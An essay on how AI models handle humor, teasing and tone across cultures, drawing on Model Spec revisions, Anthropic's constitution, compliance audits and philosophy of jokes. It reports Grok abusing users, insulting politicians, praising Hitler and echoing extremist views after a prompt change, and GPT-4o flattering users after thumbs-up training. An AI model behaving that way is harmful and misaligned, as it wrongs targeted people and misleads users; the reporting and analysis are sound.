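OpenAI kept a chapter on style in its Model Spec through the revision of August 18, 2026, and dropped it on October 29. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a report by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 comparing the two versions, lists "Love humanity" and "Be warm" among the old chapter's headings. In the new introduction, OpenAI says it has deliberately left many details of style and personality open to users' preferences.

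OpenAI's stated reason, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The company now arranges its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept some stronger defaults. For example, the model should still approach questions objectively and shouldn't take a side merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

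A new default under "care" is that the model follows the social and professional norms of the setting. 日本時事新聞 adds that care extends beyond the user to people who appear in the work or rely on it, which is useful when judging irreverent jokes. But a setting can have more than one set of norms. If a Turkish guest asks for a teasing toast to give at an English wedding, the couple's friends may expect insults that would shock the guest's parents.

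The other relevant addition covers memories, earlier conversations and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the new rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model also should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, so a user who asks for a roast once has not agreed to be insulted in later conversations.

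The model also has to consider who will read what it writes. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. The same principle would keep a private running joke about the boss out of an email to the boss.

One of the new examples, about dessert, suggests a sensible way to handle jokes. A user who once asked the assistant to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because ordering the cake at once would ignore the earlier request and flatly refusing would take it too far. If a user who once asked for no jokes about their divorce now makes one, the assistant could ask whether jokes about it are now welcome.

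OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An assistant would be doing this if it consoled a joking student because it had decided the student was secretly miserable.

OpenAI removed or reduced passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and described this as deleting style guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks the cuts went too far. He replies that loving humanity "is not a 'style'", and he would have given it more weight. The objection is fair, since kindness affects what an assistant does as well as how it sounds. But the new value of care includes some of the same ideas, and deleting a heading doesn't show that models will become less kind.

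Mowshowitz's complaint about the new examples is more relevant to humor. He says many of them have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The older examples about tone had the same weakness. It's easy to satisfy a professor who asks for a roast, but much harder to tell whether someone who jokes about a failure wants the assistant to joke along.

The revision removes some American office manners from the written rules, but not from the model. With fewer rules about style, more of the default tone comes from training text and raters, and it is harder for outsiders to tell what the default is supposed to be.

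### Anthropic's character and xAI's instructions

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution describes the character the company hopes its assistant, Claude, will have, with traits such as curiosity, warmth, directness and courage. Claude should be able to play and have fun where appropriate, and it can adapt its tone to the setting, as an actor does, while keeping the same values. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

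Users can ask Claude for crude language and for blunt or harsh feedback. A business that builds on Claude can restrict its tone, but it can't make Claude demean users in ways they would not want. That wording allows a roast when the user asks for one. Anthropic also considers it a failure when Claude moralizes to people who haven't asked for it.

Anthropic wants Claude to behave in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and adds that this doesn't mean being bland. The aim is attractive, but it doesn't settle how to answer a joke. Many people could accept a neutral reply to the exam message, including some who would have enjoyed a tease more.

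xAI went the other way. When it launched Grok in November 2023, it said the chatbot had "a rebellious streak" and advised people who hate humor not to use it. In May 2025, after an unauthorized change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts. These are instructions that a developer places in front of every conversation. They are far shorter than OpenAI's rules, and a change takes effect immediately, without retraining the model. An instruction in early July 2025 told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported.

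### What followed when Grok was rude

In March 2025 an Indian user of X asked Grok to name his ten best mutual followers. When Grok didn't answer, he swore at it in Hindi. Grok replied with the list and some abusive Hindi slang, and later wrote that it had only been having a little fun. Other users found this hilarious and tried to provoke more. India's information technology ministry said it was in contact with X about the language, though officials later said they had sent no formal notice.

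Grok was following the user's lead, which is often a good idea. OpenAI's assistant does something similar when it answers "yooooooooo" with "Yo!" But Grok was swearing at a stranger, and the rest of the country could read it.

On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara blocked dozens of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

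Plenty of people outside Turkey object to that law. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the free expression of a man convicted over Facebook posts, including a cartoon of Erdoğan in a dress. An assistant that refused all satire of Erdoğan would therefore be taking a side in a dispute. But the court order covered plain abuse as well as political irreverence. Grok's posts reportedly included vulgar remarks about the president's late mother, which many people would find nasty in any country.

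The worst posts came that same week, on July 8, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. Jewish organizations condemned the posts, and xAI deleted many of them and apologized. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts."

xAI blamed a software change that had been live for about 16 hours. It had added instructions telling Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to the company, these lines led Grok to echo users' extremist views when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

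This account is plausible, but xAI was reporting on its own mistake, and several instructions changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The combination was clearly risky, because a bot that is allowed to offend and told to match its surroundings will become hateful when its surroundings are. OpenAI's rules of October 2025 also let users make the assistant ruder, but no tone a user chose could override the rule against hatred of protected groups.

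Poland's digital affairs minister said in July 2025 that he would report Grok to the European Commission after it produced vulgar insults about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. In November 2025, French prosecutors extended an investigation of X to cover a Grok post with the claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualized images of real women without their consent, which is a different kind of failure from a rude joke.

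Not all of these cases show that Grok broke local customs. One way to sort them is to ask whether the same objection would arise in another country. The legal complaint about insulting Erdoğan would not arise in Britain, where mocking a prime minister is routine. Few people anywhere would mind a Hindi swear word used in private between two people who both enjoy it.

Praise for Hitler would be vile in either place, even though some users of X cheered it on. Denying the purpose of the gas chambers is a crime in France and legal in the United States, but the denial is false whatever the law says. To prevent these failures, the developer needed to set limits that apply in every language and test the bot before the new instructions went live. Better knowledge of Turkish or Indian manners would not have prevented them.

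### Do models follow the instructions they have?

OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models did not fully reflect its rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company said the same of the 2026 version. A published rule about tone is therefore good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of how its models behave with users.

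An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users excessively, even though OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery. The company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it later said that changes of this kind had made the model more flattering. If users in one country reward jokes with a thumbs-up and users elsewhere rarely press the button, such training could shift an assistant's humor toward the first group's tastes without anyone changing a rule.

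Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers more systematically in *SpecEval* (2025). They split the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test messages for each. Other models then judged whether each reply complied. In the main comparison, a company's own model judged compliance with that company's guidelines, on the reasoning that a company's products should at least agree with one another.

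Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. Each model was tested against different rules, so the scores don't rank the companies fairly. Google's rules came from a 2022 research chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic's from a 2023 constitution that it has since replaced. The researchers also chose messages to draw out a range of good and bad replies, so the scores don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

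Several of the statements concern tone. OpenAI wanted its assistant to be "rationally optimistic", and in one test message a student who had failed an exam wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by promising more than it had grounds to, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. The student with 19% on a statistics final could have run into the same problem, since a model can slip into reassurance even when its developer has told it not to sugar-coat.

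OpenAI's rule on refusals at the time called for a brief apology and a short statement that the assistant couldn't help, without preaching. OpenAI's models mostly followed it. Claude and Gemini models did badly because their refusals were often long and could seem judgmental. By October 2025, OpenAI still banned preaching but preferred a brief explanation and as much safe help as possible, so some of those long refusals might have scored better a few months later.

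Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules less well than the older GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's less well than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the models used as judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash was fairly lenient and GPT-4.1 fairly harsh, and both slightly favored their own replies when applying their own company's rules, so a difference of a few points may reflect the judge. The audit tested models from 2024 and 2025 and compared companies and rules, not languages, so it can't show whether today's assistants keep the same tone in Hindi as in English.

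Another audit suggests that unclear instructions are part of the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed sharply on over 70,000 of the requests. OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's rules far more often on requests where they disagreed with one another. Some of those rules conflicted, and others were too vague to identify one right answer.

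The instructions on humor could cause the same problem. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted its assistant to be playful but also appropriate to show a doctor. If a user wrote "Got 19% lol" about a test, one model could reasonably make a gentle joke and another could offer to go over the missed topics. An auditor would struggle to say which had broken the rules.

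## Is a joke's acceptability only a matter of local custom?

Someone who objects to a joke may mean that it breaks etiquette, that it wrongs somebody, or that it isn't funny. Local custom largely decides etiquette, but it is less clear that custom decides whether a joke wrongs somebody or is funny. Even better-written rules about humor would need to specify which of these faults they are meant to prevent.

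Suppose Omar, a junior employee, is at a farewell party for Ruth, a manager known for her long emails. He says, "We'll miss Ruth's emails. Some of us are still reading the first one." In an office where juniors don't tease managers, Omar has broken etiquette, but the line may be funny and Ruth may enjoy it. If he knows she is leaving because an illness makes her ramble, he wrongs her, even if everyone in the office teases each other and the guests laugh. If he has used the same line at the last five farewell parties, it may be polite and harmless but no longer funny.

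### Does a moral flaw make a joke less funny?

*Just Joking* (Gaut, 1998) defends ethicism, the view that ethically bad attitudes a teller shows through a joke's content count against its humor. The teller must really hold the attitude. Loving parents who tell jokes about dead babies are only imagining a callous outlook, so ethicism doesn't count their jokes as flawed, but it would if a child abuser told them. A flawed joke can still be partly funny, such as a clever joke about the Irish told by a bigot. Gaut thinks the joke loses this flaw when someone who likes the Irish tells it.

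To the objection that people do laugh at vicious jokes, Gaut replies that "funny" describes what merits amusement, which may differ from what causes it. Similarly, people who argue about whether a book is boring discuss its contents rather than how many readers it bored. He also denies that cruelty makes a good insult funny. When the British politician Denis Healey compared criticism from Geoffrey Howe to "being savaged by a dead sheep", the comparison suited a feeble attack by a thick-skinned man with woolly hair. Gaut argues that if the remark had deeply wounded Howe, it would have been unjust and its humor flawed.

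The philosopher Noël Carroll makes a weaker claim, that immorality *sometimes* makes a joke less funny. His best argument is that fear prevents amusement. An infant may laugh when her caregiver pulls a funny face and cry when a stranger pulls the same one. Carroll (2018), in *When is someone "just joking"?*, argues that malice has a similar effect on the targets of a joke. Irish listeners may enjoy a drinking joke from an Irish friend and recoil from it when the teller means to demean them. This explains the targets' reaction well, but it doesn't show that the joke is less funny to the bigot's friends, who have nothing to fear.

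Daniel Jacobson argued in 1997 that what is funny about morally dubious jokes is "often just what makes them offensive" (quoted in Myers 2023, *It's Okay to Laugh at Fat Bastard*). He and Justin D'Arms later accused moral philosophers of confusing whether it is wrong to feel an emotion with whether the emotion fits its object. A widower may have a duty to hold back his grief for his children's sake, but his wife's death is no less sad. Likewise, a joke may still be funny even if we have a duty not to be amused by it.

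This is a serious problem for Gaut. If "merits amusement" means that amusement is morally right, he has assumed his conclusion. If it means that the joke has the qualities that make things funny, he still has to show that malice reduces them. *In Defense of Comic Pluralism* (Sharadin, 2017) argues that a moral flaw can make a joke either less funny or funnier. Disgust often spoils a joke, but sometimes people are amused before they have time to disapprove, and the clash between the two reactions adds to the humor.

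Gaut also believes that good attitudes can improve a joke. In 1809 the playwright Richard Sheridan sat drinking while his theater burned down. When a friend remarked on his calm, he asked to be allowed "a glass of wine by his own fireside". Gaut thinks Sheridan's courage makes the line funnier. But virtue doesn't reliably help. The philosopher David Shoemaker points out that nobody could improve a joke about flatulent cows by also denouncing climate change, according to The Critic's *Can jokes in terrible taste ever be funny?* (2024).

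Jacobson has the better argument about what is funny, though Carroll is right that people who notice malice often stop laughing. So when an assistant declines to write a cruel joke about a user's classmate, it can give the real objection, that the joke would hurt the classmate, but it shouldn't claim that the joke isn't funny.

### When teasing wrongs someone

Shoemaker's book *Wisecracks* (2024) is about improvised teasing and mockery among friends and family. He thinks meanness, deception and stereotyping are real moral reasons against a wisecrack, but that its benefits can outweigh them. In *Living a Wisecracking Life*, a conversation with the comedian Will Franken, Shoemaker defines mockery as humorously drawing attention to someone's flaw or failure. He says it should sting a little, but it can also correct a fault, humble a bully or show affection in a family that can't express it directly.

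Getting the balance right takes empathy. Shoemaker's "Buffoons" have too little and laugh at every misfortune, while his "Prigs" refuse to be amused by anything with a trace of meanness. When Shoemaker had prostate cancer, he wanted a little sympathy, but mostly for friends to tell him to come out for a drink because he wasn't dead yet.

He draws two controversial conclusions. One is that treating disabled people as off limits for mockery can exclude them from teasing that bonds other friends. The other is that the rule against "punching down", or mocking people with less power, doesn't work because there is no neutral way to decide who is down. Evangelical Christians, for example, have low status in many universities but considerable power elsewhere. He would rather ask whether a crowd is piling on one person.

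The philosopher Jeanette Bicknell offers a better replacement for the rule. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2008), she thinks the moral fault in an offensive joke is exploiting someone's vulnerability for humor. Vulnerability changes with time and context, so the person joking has to consider the particular target. Ruth outranks Omar, but her illness makes her vulnerable to a joke about rambling.

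Shoemaker also separates harm from offense. People can be harmed without knowing it, but they always know when they are offended, and he gives little weight to complaints from people who call a joke offensive without being offended themselves. But a guest who knows about Ruth's illness can still object on her behalf that Omar has wronged her, whether or not anyone in the room is offended. The larger weakness in his account is that the joker usually does the weighing, and teasers tend to overestimate how kind they seem.

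Ted Cohen, another philosopher, explains why the teller's identity matters so much. His book *Jokes* (1999) argues that every joke is "conditional", because the audience has to supply something, even if only an understanding of the language. First Things' *Pure Jokes* repeats one of his examples. A college president learns that mathematicians are cheap to employ because they need only pencils, paper and wastebaskets, and that philosophers are even cheaper because they don't need wastebaskets. A listener has to know philosophy's reputation for never discarding an idea to get the joke.

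When such a joke succeeds, teller and hearer discover that they belong together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Comedy is no laughing matter* describes Cohen's two parts of this intimacy: a shared background of beliefs and preferences, and a shared feeling in response to the joke. Philosophers can tell one another the wastebasket joke as a joke about "us", but it would be a joke about "them" if it came from a college president who was about to close their department.

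### The case for relativism

The Greek historian Herodotus told a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They said that nothing would. Darius then asked the Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead, what would persuade them to burn the bodies as Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus concluded that custom is king of all.

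The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1975 that judgments about what a person ought morally to do make sense only in relation to an agreement, usually unspoken, among a group of people, just as a dog is large only in relation to some class of animals. People can still be plainly wrong within such an agreement, so even the strongest form of moral relativism doesn't hold that all conduct is acceptable.

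Relativism is more plausible for jokes than for murder, because a stabbing injures a person under any custom, while a remark is an insult only by convention. Where custom requires a man to tease his wife's brother, for example, respectful silence may offend. People who know all the facts about a joke can also still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Those who think they have found a universal standard have often generalized from their own surroundings, much as OpenAI's old rules on tone reflected the manners of an American office.

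For a developer, the most damaging objection is that people within a country rarely agree about jokes. Even on hate speech, most of the disagreement in the five-country study had little to do with nationality. Without a consensus, somebody has to declare what the custom is, often a judge, an elder or a government. A court in Ankara can state Turkish law on insulting the president, but it can't represent the views of Turks who share cartoons of him.

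A relativist can reply that the relevant customs are those of smaller groups, such as a family or a hospital ward. But everyone belongs to several groups, and relativism doesn't determine which group's customs apply when a nurse jokes with a patient's son. As the groups get smaller, relativism also comes closer to the view that a joke's acceptability is a matter of each person's taste.

Another objection to relativism is that if a joke is wrong only when it breaks the group's agreement, the first person to object to a popular kind of cruelty must have been mistaken. Relativists can answer that reformers appeal to deeper values the group already holds, and reformers often do. This answer is less convincing when the victims lived in the same society but had no say in the agreement. Gaut, for example, imagines Romans who found it hilarious to watch animals tear slaves apart.

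Relativism also gives less support to tolerance than people expect. "Respect other people's customs" is a rule for everyone, so a strict relativist can't recommend it to a group that rejects it.

Herodotus' own story suggests a different conclusion. The Greeks and the Callatians both believed they owed honor to their dead fathers but disagreed about which treatment of the body showed it.

### Respect and its local signs

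Two philosophers have developed this idea for manners. Sarah Buss argued in 1999 that manners let people directly acknowledge one another's worth, as well as keeping social life running smoothly, so rudeness can be a moral failing. Cheshire Calhoun argued in 2000 that civility communicates respect, tolerance and consideration, which requires signs that other people can read. A guest who feels respect but walks into a Japanese home in outdoor shoes has failed to show it.

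On this view, the duty to show respect can be universal while the gestures that show it are local. This explains why a traveler should learn the local manners, which is difficult to justify under strict relativism. It also allows for criticism of local manners. For example, a custom that requires servants to put up with insults they may not return can be criticized for denying them respect.

Friends have the same duty to respect each other whether their culture shows respect through rude banter or through compliments. A person who tells a friend "Come here, you useless old fool" relies on a convention that both people know, and the insult conveys trust that the friend can take it.

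The convention can't settle every case, because some members of the group don't enjoy the teasing. The *Big Brother* housemates who laughed in company and complained in private knew what the teasing was supposed to mean. Custom gives the teaser a reasonable first guess, but respect for the other person requires stopping if the guess was wrong. "I was only joking" is a poor excuse for continuing. Alward (2021), in *Just Kidding*, analyzes the excuse as a denial that the speaker was asserting anything and a claim that they were speaking humorously. Both can be true even if the speaker ignored the other person's distress.

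Mockery of religion is harder for Buss and Calhoun's approach because people disagree about the duty itself. Many secular satirists believe they owe respect to believers but not to beliefs, while many believers think everyone owes reverence to God or a prophet. No choice of gesture can satisfy both sides. Even similar countries can disagree about how much protection religion needs. Norway banned the Monty Python film *Life of Brian* for a time, and advertisements in neighboring Sweden called it so funny that Norway had banned it.

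The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has tried to distinguish attacks on people's standing in society from offense to their beliefs. By his test, a cartoon that presents Muslims as terrorists attacks people, while a joke about a doctrine doesn't. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood doubted that the two can be separated so neatly. Writing in 2009 about the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, she argued that many Muslims felt them as an injury to an intimate relationship with the Prophet, more like an insult to a loved one than a broken rule. Her account explains the pain well, but it can't by itself show that other people must refrain from such cartoons, since people form equally intimate attachments to political leaders.

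The other complaints about a joke don't resolve this dispute. After gunmen killed 12 people in the 2015 attack on the French satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the American cartoonist Garry Trudeau argued that satire should punch up. An essay in *The Point* replies that calling a joke unfunny because it punches down is a category mistake. That may be correct, but a believer who calls the joke wrong, rather than unfunny, hasn't made that mistake. Krutul (2026) quotes the philosopher Abe Matthew, who sees moral value in laughing at a joke about one's own values because it means taking a critic's perspective. That is a good reason for believers to try it, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to demand that they laugh.

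An assistant can at least use the part of Waldron's distinction that most people accept. If a user wants a sketch about a vicar whose sermons put the choir to sleep, it can write one without suggesting that Anglicans are stupid. But if a user asks it to ridicule a prophet, no wording would be neutral between people who recognize a duty of reverence and those who don't.

### Does an assistant have standing to tease?

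Philosophers use "standing" for a right that depends on who someone is. A notorious liar may lack the standing to scold others for lying, even when the scolding is accurate. Similarly, an AI assistant could write a funny, well-judged tease but lack the standing to deliver it.

Cohen's account suggests that an AI assistant lacks the standing to tell insider jokes. It can explain the joke that philosophers don't need wastebaskets, so it has the background knowledge, but it has never sat through a department meeting, and nobody has established that it shares the feeling behind the joke. If it tells the joke as one of "us", it falsely claims to belong to the group.

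The wisecracks Shoemaker describes also depend on relationships. People say they don't know someone well enough to tease them, and an assistant often knows a user only from a few lines of text. Shoemaker and Franken also discuss comedians who confess intimate details on stage so that the audience will laugh as friends would. Shoemaker calls this an "unearned connection", and a company that wants users to keep coming back has a motive to make its assistant create one. When friends banter, both can get hurt, but an assistant may have nothing at stake.

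Under Gaut's theory, an assistant's joke may be morally flawed even if the assistant feels no contempt. When nobody knows who told a joke or why, Gaut judges it by the attitude a reasonable person would assign to the teller. Users know very little about an assistant's attitudes, if it has any, so they have to judge its jokes this way. A line that would be obviously affectionate from an old friend may seem contemptuous from an assistant.

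The best argument on the other side is consent. A user who writes "Go on, roast me" has given permission, and people accept teasing from comedians and quiz hosts they have never met. In a private chat, there is also no crowd to join in the teasing. A conversation also gives the user and the assistant some shared history. If a user has spent an hour struggling with a spreadsheet and called it a demon, the assistant can ask whether the demon has accepted the new formula. Shoemaker's point about exclusion also applies, because an assistant that always answers disabled users' jokes with solemn concern treats those users as fragile.

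These arguments support a limited permission to tease, which comes from the user and covers only the subjects the user has invited jokes about. A student who asks for a roast about a statistics exam has invited jokes about the exam, and perhaps about guessing, but not about their accent or their parents. The lack of a shared past is a reason for the assistant to start mildly and stop at the first flat reply, but not a reason never to tease.

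Insider humor needs a stricter rule, because one user can't grant the assistant membership on behalf of a whole group. The assistant can still help an insider write such jokes, as with the paramedic's farewell speech, because the user will be the one telling them. In its own voice, it can usually respond to the part of a joke that doesn't require membership. If a deaf user writes, "I've never heard a complaint about my cooking," the assistant could answer, "Your guests may still be chewing," which jokes only about the cooking.

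## Can one written specification set the right tone everywhere?

One specification can set the same limits and the same method for choosing a tone everywhere, but it probably can't set the same tone. Even if people everywhere owe each other respect and only the signs of it vary by culture, a developer has to decide how its assistant will learn which signs a particular user takes as friendly. Developers can use any of four main designs or combine them.

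| Design | How the assistant decides whether to tease | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious default | It stays neutral with everyone who hasn't asked for a joke | A stranger who is hiding distress | People who enjoy teasing get stiff replies |
| Context rule | It applies one general principle by reading the conversation | A user who opens with a tease | The assistant misreads the signs |
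| Country rules | It follows separate norms for each country or language | A custom that nearly everyone in the country shares | Users who differ from their country's average |
| Settings | The user or the deploying business chooses | A user who knows what they want | Many users never choose, and businesses choose for others |

### What an opening tease is worth

If a welcome tease gains 1 point and an unwelcome one loses 9, teasing raises the expected score only when the chance that it's welcome is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

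Now suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in each of two countries. In country A, 95% would welcome a tease, and in country B, 40% would. If the assistant can't tell which country a user is from, the chance that a tease will be welcome is 67.5%, so it shouldn't tease anyone. Users in country A then miss out on teasing that would be worth half a point each on average.

Teasing only in country A would ignore the evidence that users provide about themselves. Suppose that half of the people who welcome teasing open with a tease of their own, such as "Morning, you useless toaster", and that 2% of the others do too. In country B, 200 of the 400 people who would welcome a tease and 12 of the 600 who wouldn't would open this way. So about 94% of the people there who open with a tease (200 of 212) would welcome one in return, compared with 40% of all users in country B. That is almost the average for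 country A.

| Whom the assistant teases | Welcome teases | Unwelcome teases | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 1,350 | 650 | −4,500 |
| Everybody in country A | 950 | 50 | 500 |
| Anybody who opens with a tease | 675 | 13 | 558 |
| Everybody in country A, and those in B who open with a tease | 1,150 | 62 | 592 |

On these numbers, reading the greeting works better than knowing the country and causes about a quarter as many unwelcome teases. It also reaches 200 people in country B whom a country rule would leave out. Using both scores highest, but only 34 points higher than using the greeting alone, and it causes 49 more unwelcome teases. If each unwelcome tease lowered the score by 10 points instead of 9, knowing the country as well would not improve the result.

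The example favors country rules because it makes the two countries extremely different. If 70% of people welcomed teasing in one country and 65% in the other, knowing a user's country would never be enough to justify teasing them. If the user teased first, the chance that they welcome teasing would rise to about 98% in both countries.

All these numbers are invented, though, and the result is sensitive to the 2%. If 4% of the people who dislike being teased opened with a tease, the chance in country B would fall to 89%, and teasing back would no longer be worthwhile there. A developer who looked only at the combined figures would miss this, because the chance across both countries would still be 96%. If the assistant mistook 5% of ordinary messages for teases, the chance in country B would also drop, to 84%.

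The calculation also assumes that people who enjoy teasing start it equally often in both countries. Where people expect the older or more senior person to start, many who would enjoy being teased will never invite it, so an assistant following a context rule will give them stiff replies.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make one AI system serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three versions. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A *steerable* one faithfully takes on a given perspective when asked. A *distributional* one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

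They were mainly thinking of opinions and advice, but the distinction is also useful for jokes. Overton pluralism suits drafts, since a user who needs a wedding toast can get a mild version and a harsh one, then pick. It doesn't suit live banter, because a single reply that teases the student about the 19%, consoles them and offers to go over the missed topics would be muddled.

Distributional pluralism would be worse. An assistant that copied the pooled population in the example would tease a random 67.5% of its users and lose about 1.5 points per user. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as simulating a survey, but point out that nobody knows which population a general assistant should copy.

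The remaining option is steering, which in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes both cultural alignment and personalization. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds adapting a model to the policies of different organizations. For humor, it makes a large difference who does the steering, because country rules rely on a developer's guess about what a user likes based on a group the user belongs to, while settings let users state their own preferences.

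### A cautious default still has a culture

An assistant that leaves out jokes by default still has a tone, even if it looks neutral. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose the best of four replies to each. In most sets, the replies differed in whether they leaned toward tradition or secular reasoning, or toward security or self-expression. In one illustration, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one.

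People varied widely within every country, but the 21 models in the comparison gave English replies that were almost all secular and focused on self-expression. Those replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. The survey measured values, not humor, and its designers wrote its replies to bring out disagreement. Still, if models' ordinary advice leans toward one set of values, the tone they use to be kind and neutral may lean the same way.

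Collecting ratings in more countries won't necessarily correct this, because raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four replies to a request in the usual way, separately and with some randomness, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked a single model to write four replies with diverse values at once, the figure rose to 60%. Training on ratings of these more varied sets shifted models toward whichever values the researchers were aiming for, while training on the usual sets barely moved them.

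The same problem could easily affect teasing. If all four candidate replies to "Got 19% lol" console the student, raters in Glasgow and Manila will both seem to like consolation. A developer who wants to learn where people enjoy being teased has to include a teasing reply.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how much people disagree. A similar dataset of jokes would be useful.

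Developers can also ask the public about the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which the company said did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise later that year with just over 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, and a model ranked the same replies by how well they followed OpenAI's specification. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time.

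This is weak evidence about tone, though it seems to favor a single specification. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts. It also warned that its ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so the model may have favored popular replies regardless of the specification. And an average of 80% could mean that three-quarters of people agree 90% of the time and the rest only 50%.

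The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Irreverent and dark jokes often touch on these subjects, so agreement about such jokes may be below 80%. OpenAI accepted that "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggested that future work could define several defaults.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning people's answers into new rules, one led by a researcher and one fully automated. For one conversation, the researcher worked out that participants would want the assistant to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. This is relevant to jokes about wanting to die, so a developer that collects opinions about dark humor should have someone read the explanations as well as count the rankings.

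### What happens when a model knows the country

An assistant can know what a chant or slogan means to local people without separate rules for each country. But it causes problems when a developer writes a rule about what people in a country enjoy.

The easiest way to adapt a model to a country is to name the country in its instructions. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with questions from international opinion surveys. Naming a country moved a model's answers closer to those of people who lived there, but some answers relied on cultural stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably make the answers most similar to those of its speakers. Naming Singapore didn't help GPT-4 predict which posts Singaporeans would call hateful.

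Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by a broad attribute can "flatten" the people it is supposed to represent. This risk is especially high for humor because national comic stereotypes are so common in training text. For example, a user in Melbourne who asks about a tax form could get the reply "No worries, ya drongo", even though few Australian accountants would write that.

A user may also have no way to tell that the assistant is guessing. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's October 2026 rules to mean that the model should work context into its replies silently or naturally where possible. This is usually good manners, but if an assistant turns formal because of a user's surname and never mentions the reason, the user can't correct the guess. It would be safer to use a likely location to choose spelling, vocabulary and references, but not to decide whether to tease.

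Personal details don't seem to work much better than a country's name. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of models' replies from 1,500 English-speaking people, along with a detailed profile of each person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another had a written description of the user in its instructions, either demographic facts alone or with a summary of what the person had liked before. A third was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together. The fourth was trained on the same ratings and also had a learned profile of each person.

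| Model | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled ratings, with a profile of each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Describing the user with demographic facts made the replies less popular, though mostly because it made them shorter. The facts included age, gender and employment status, so this wasn't a direct test of naming a country. But the result suggests that a few facts about people are a poor guide to how they want an assistant to talk.

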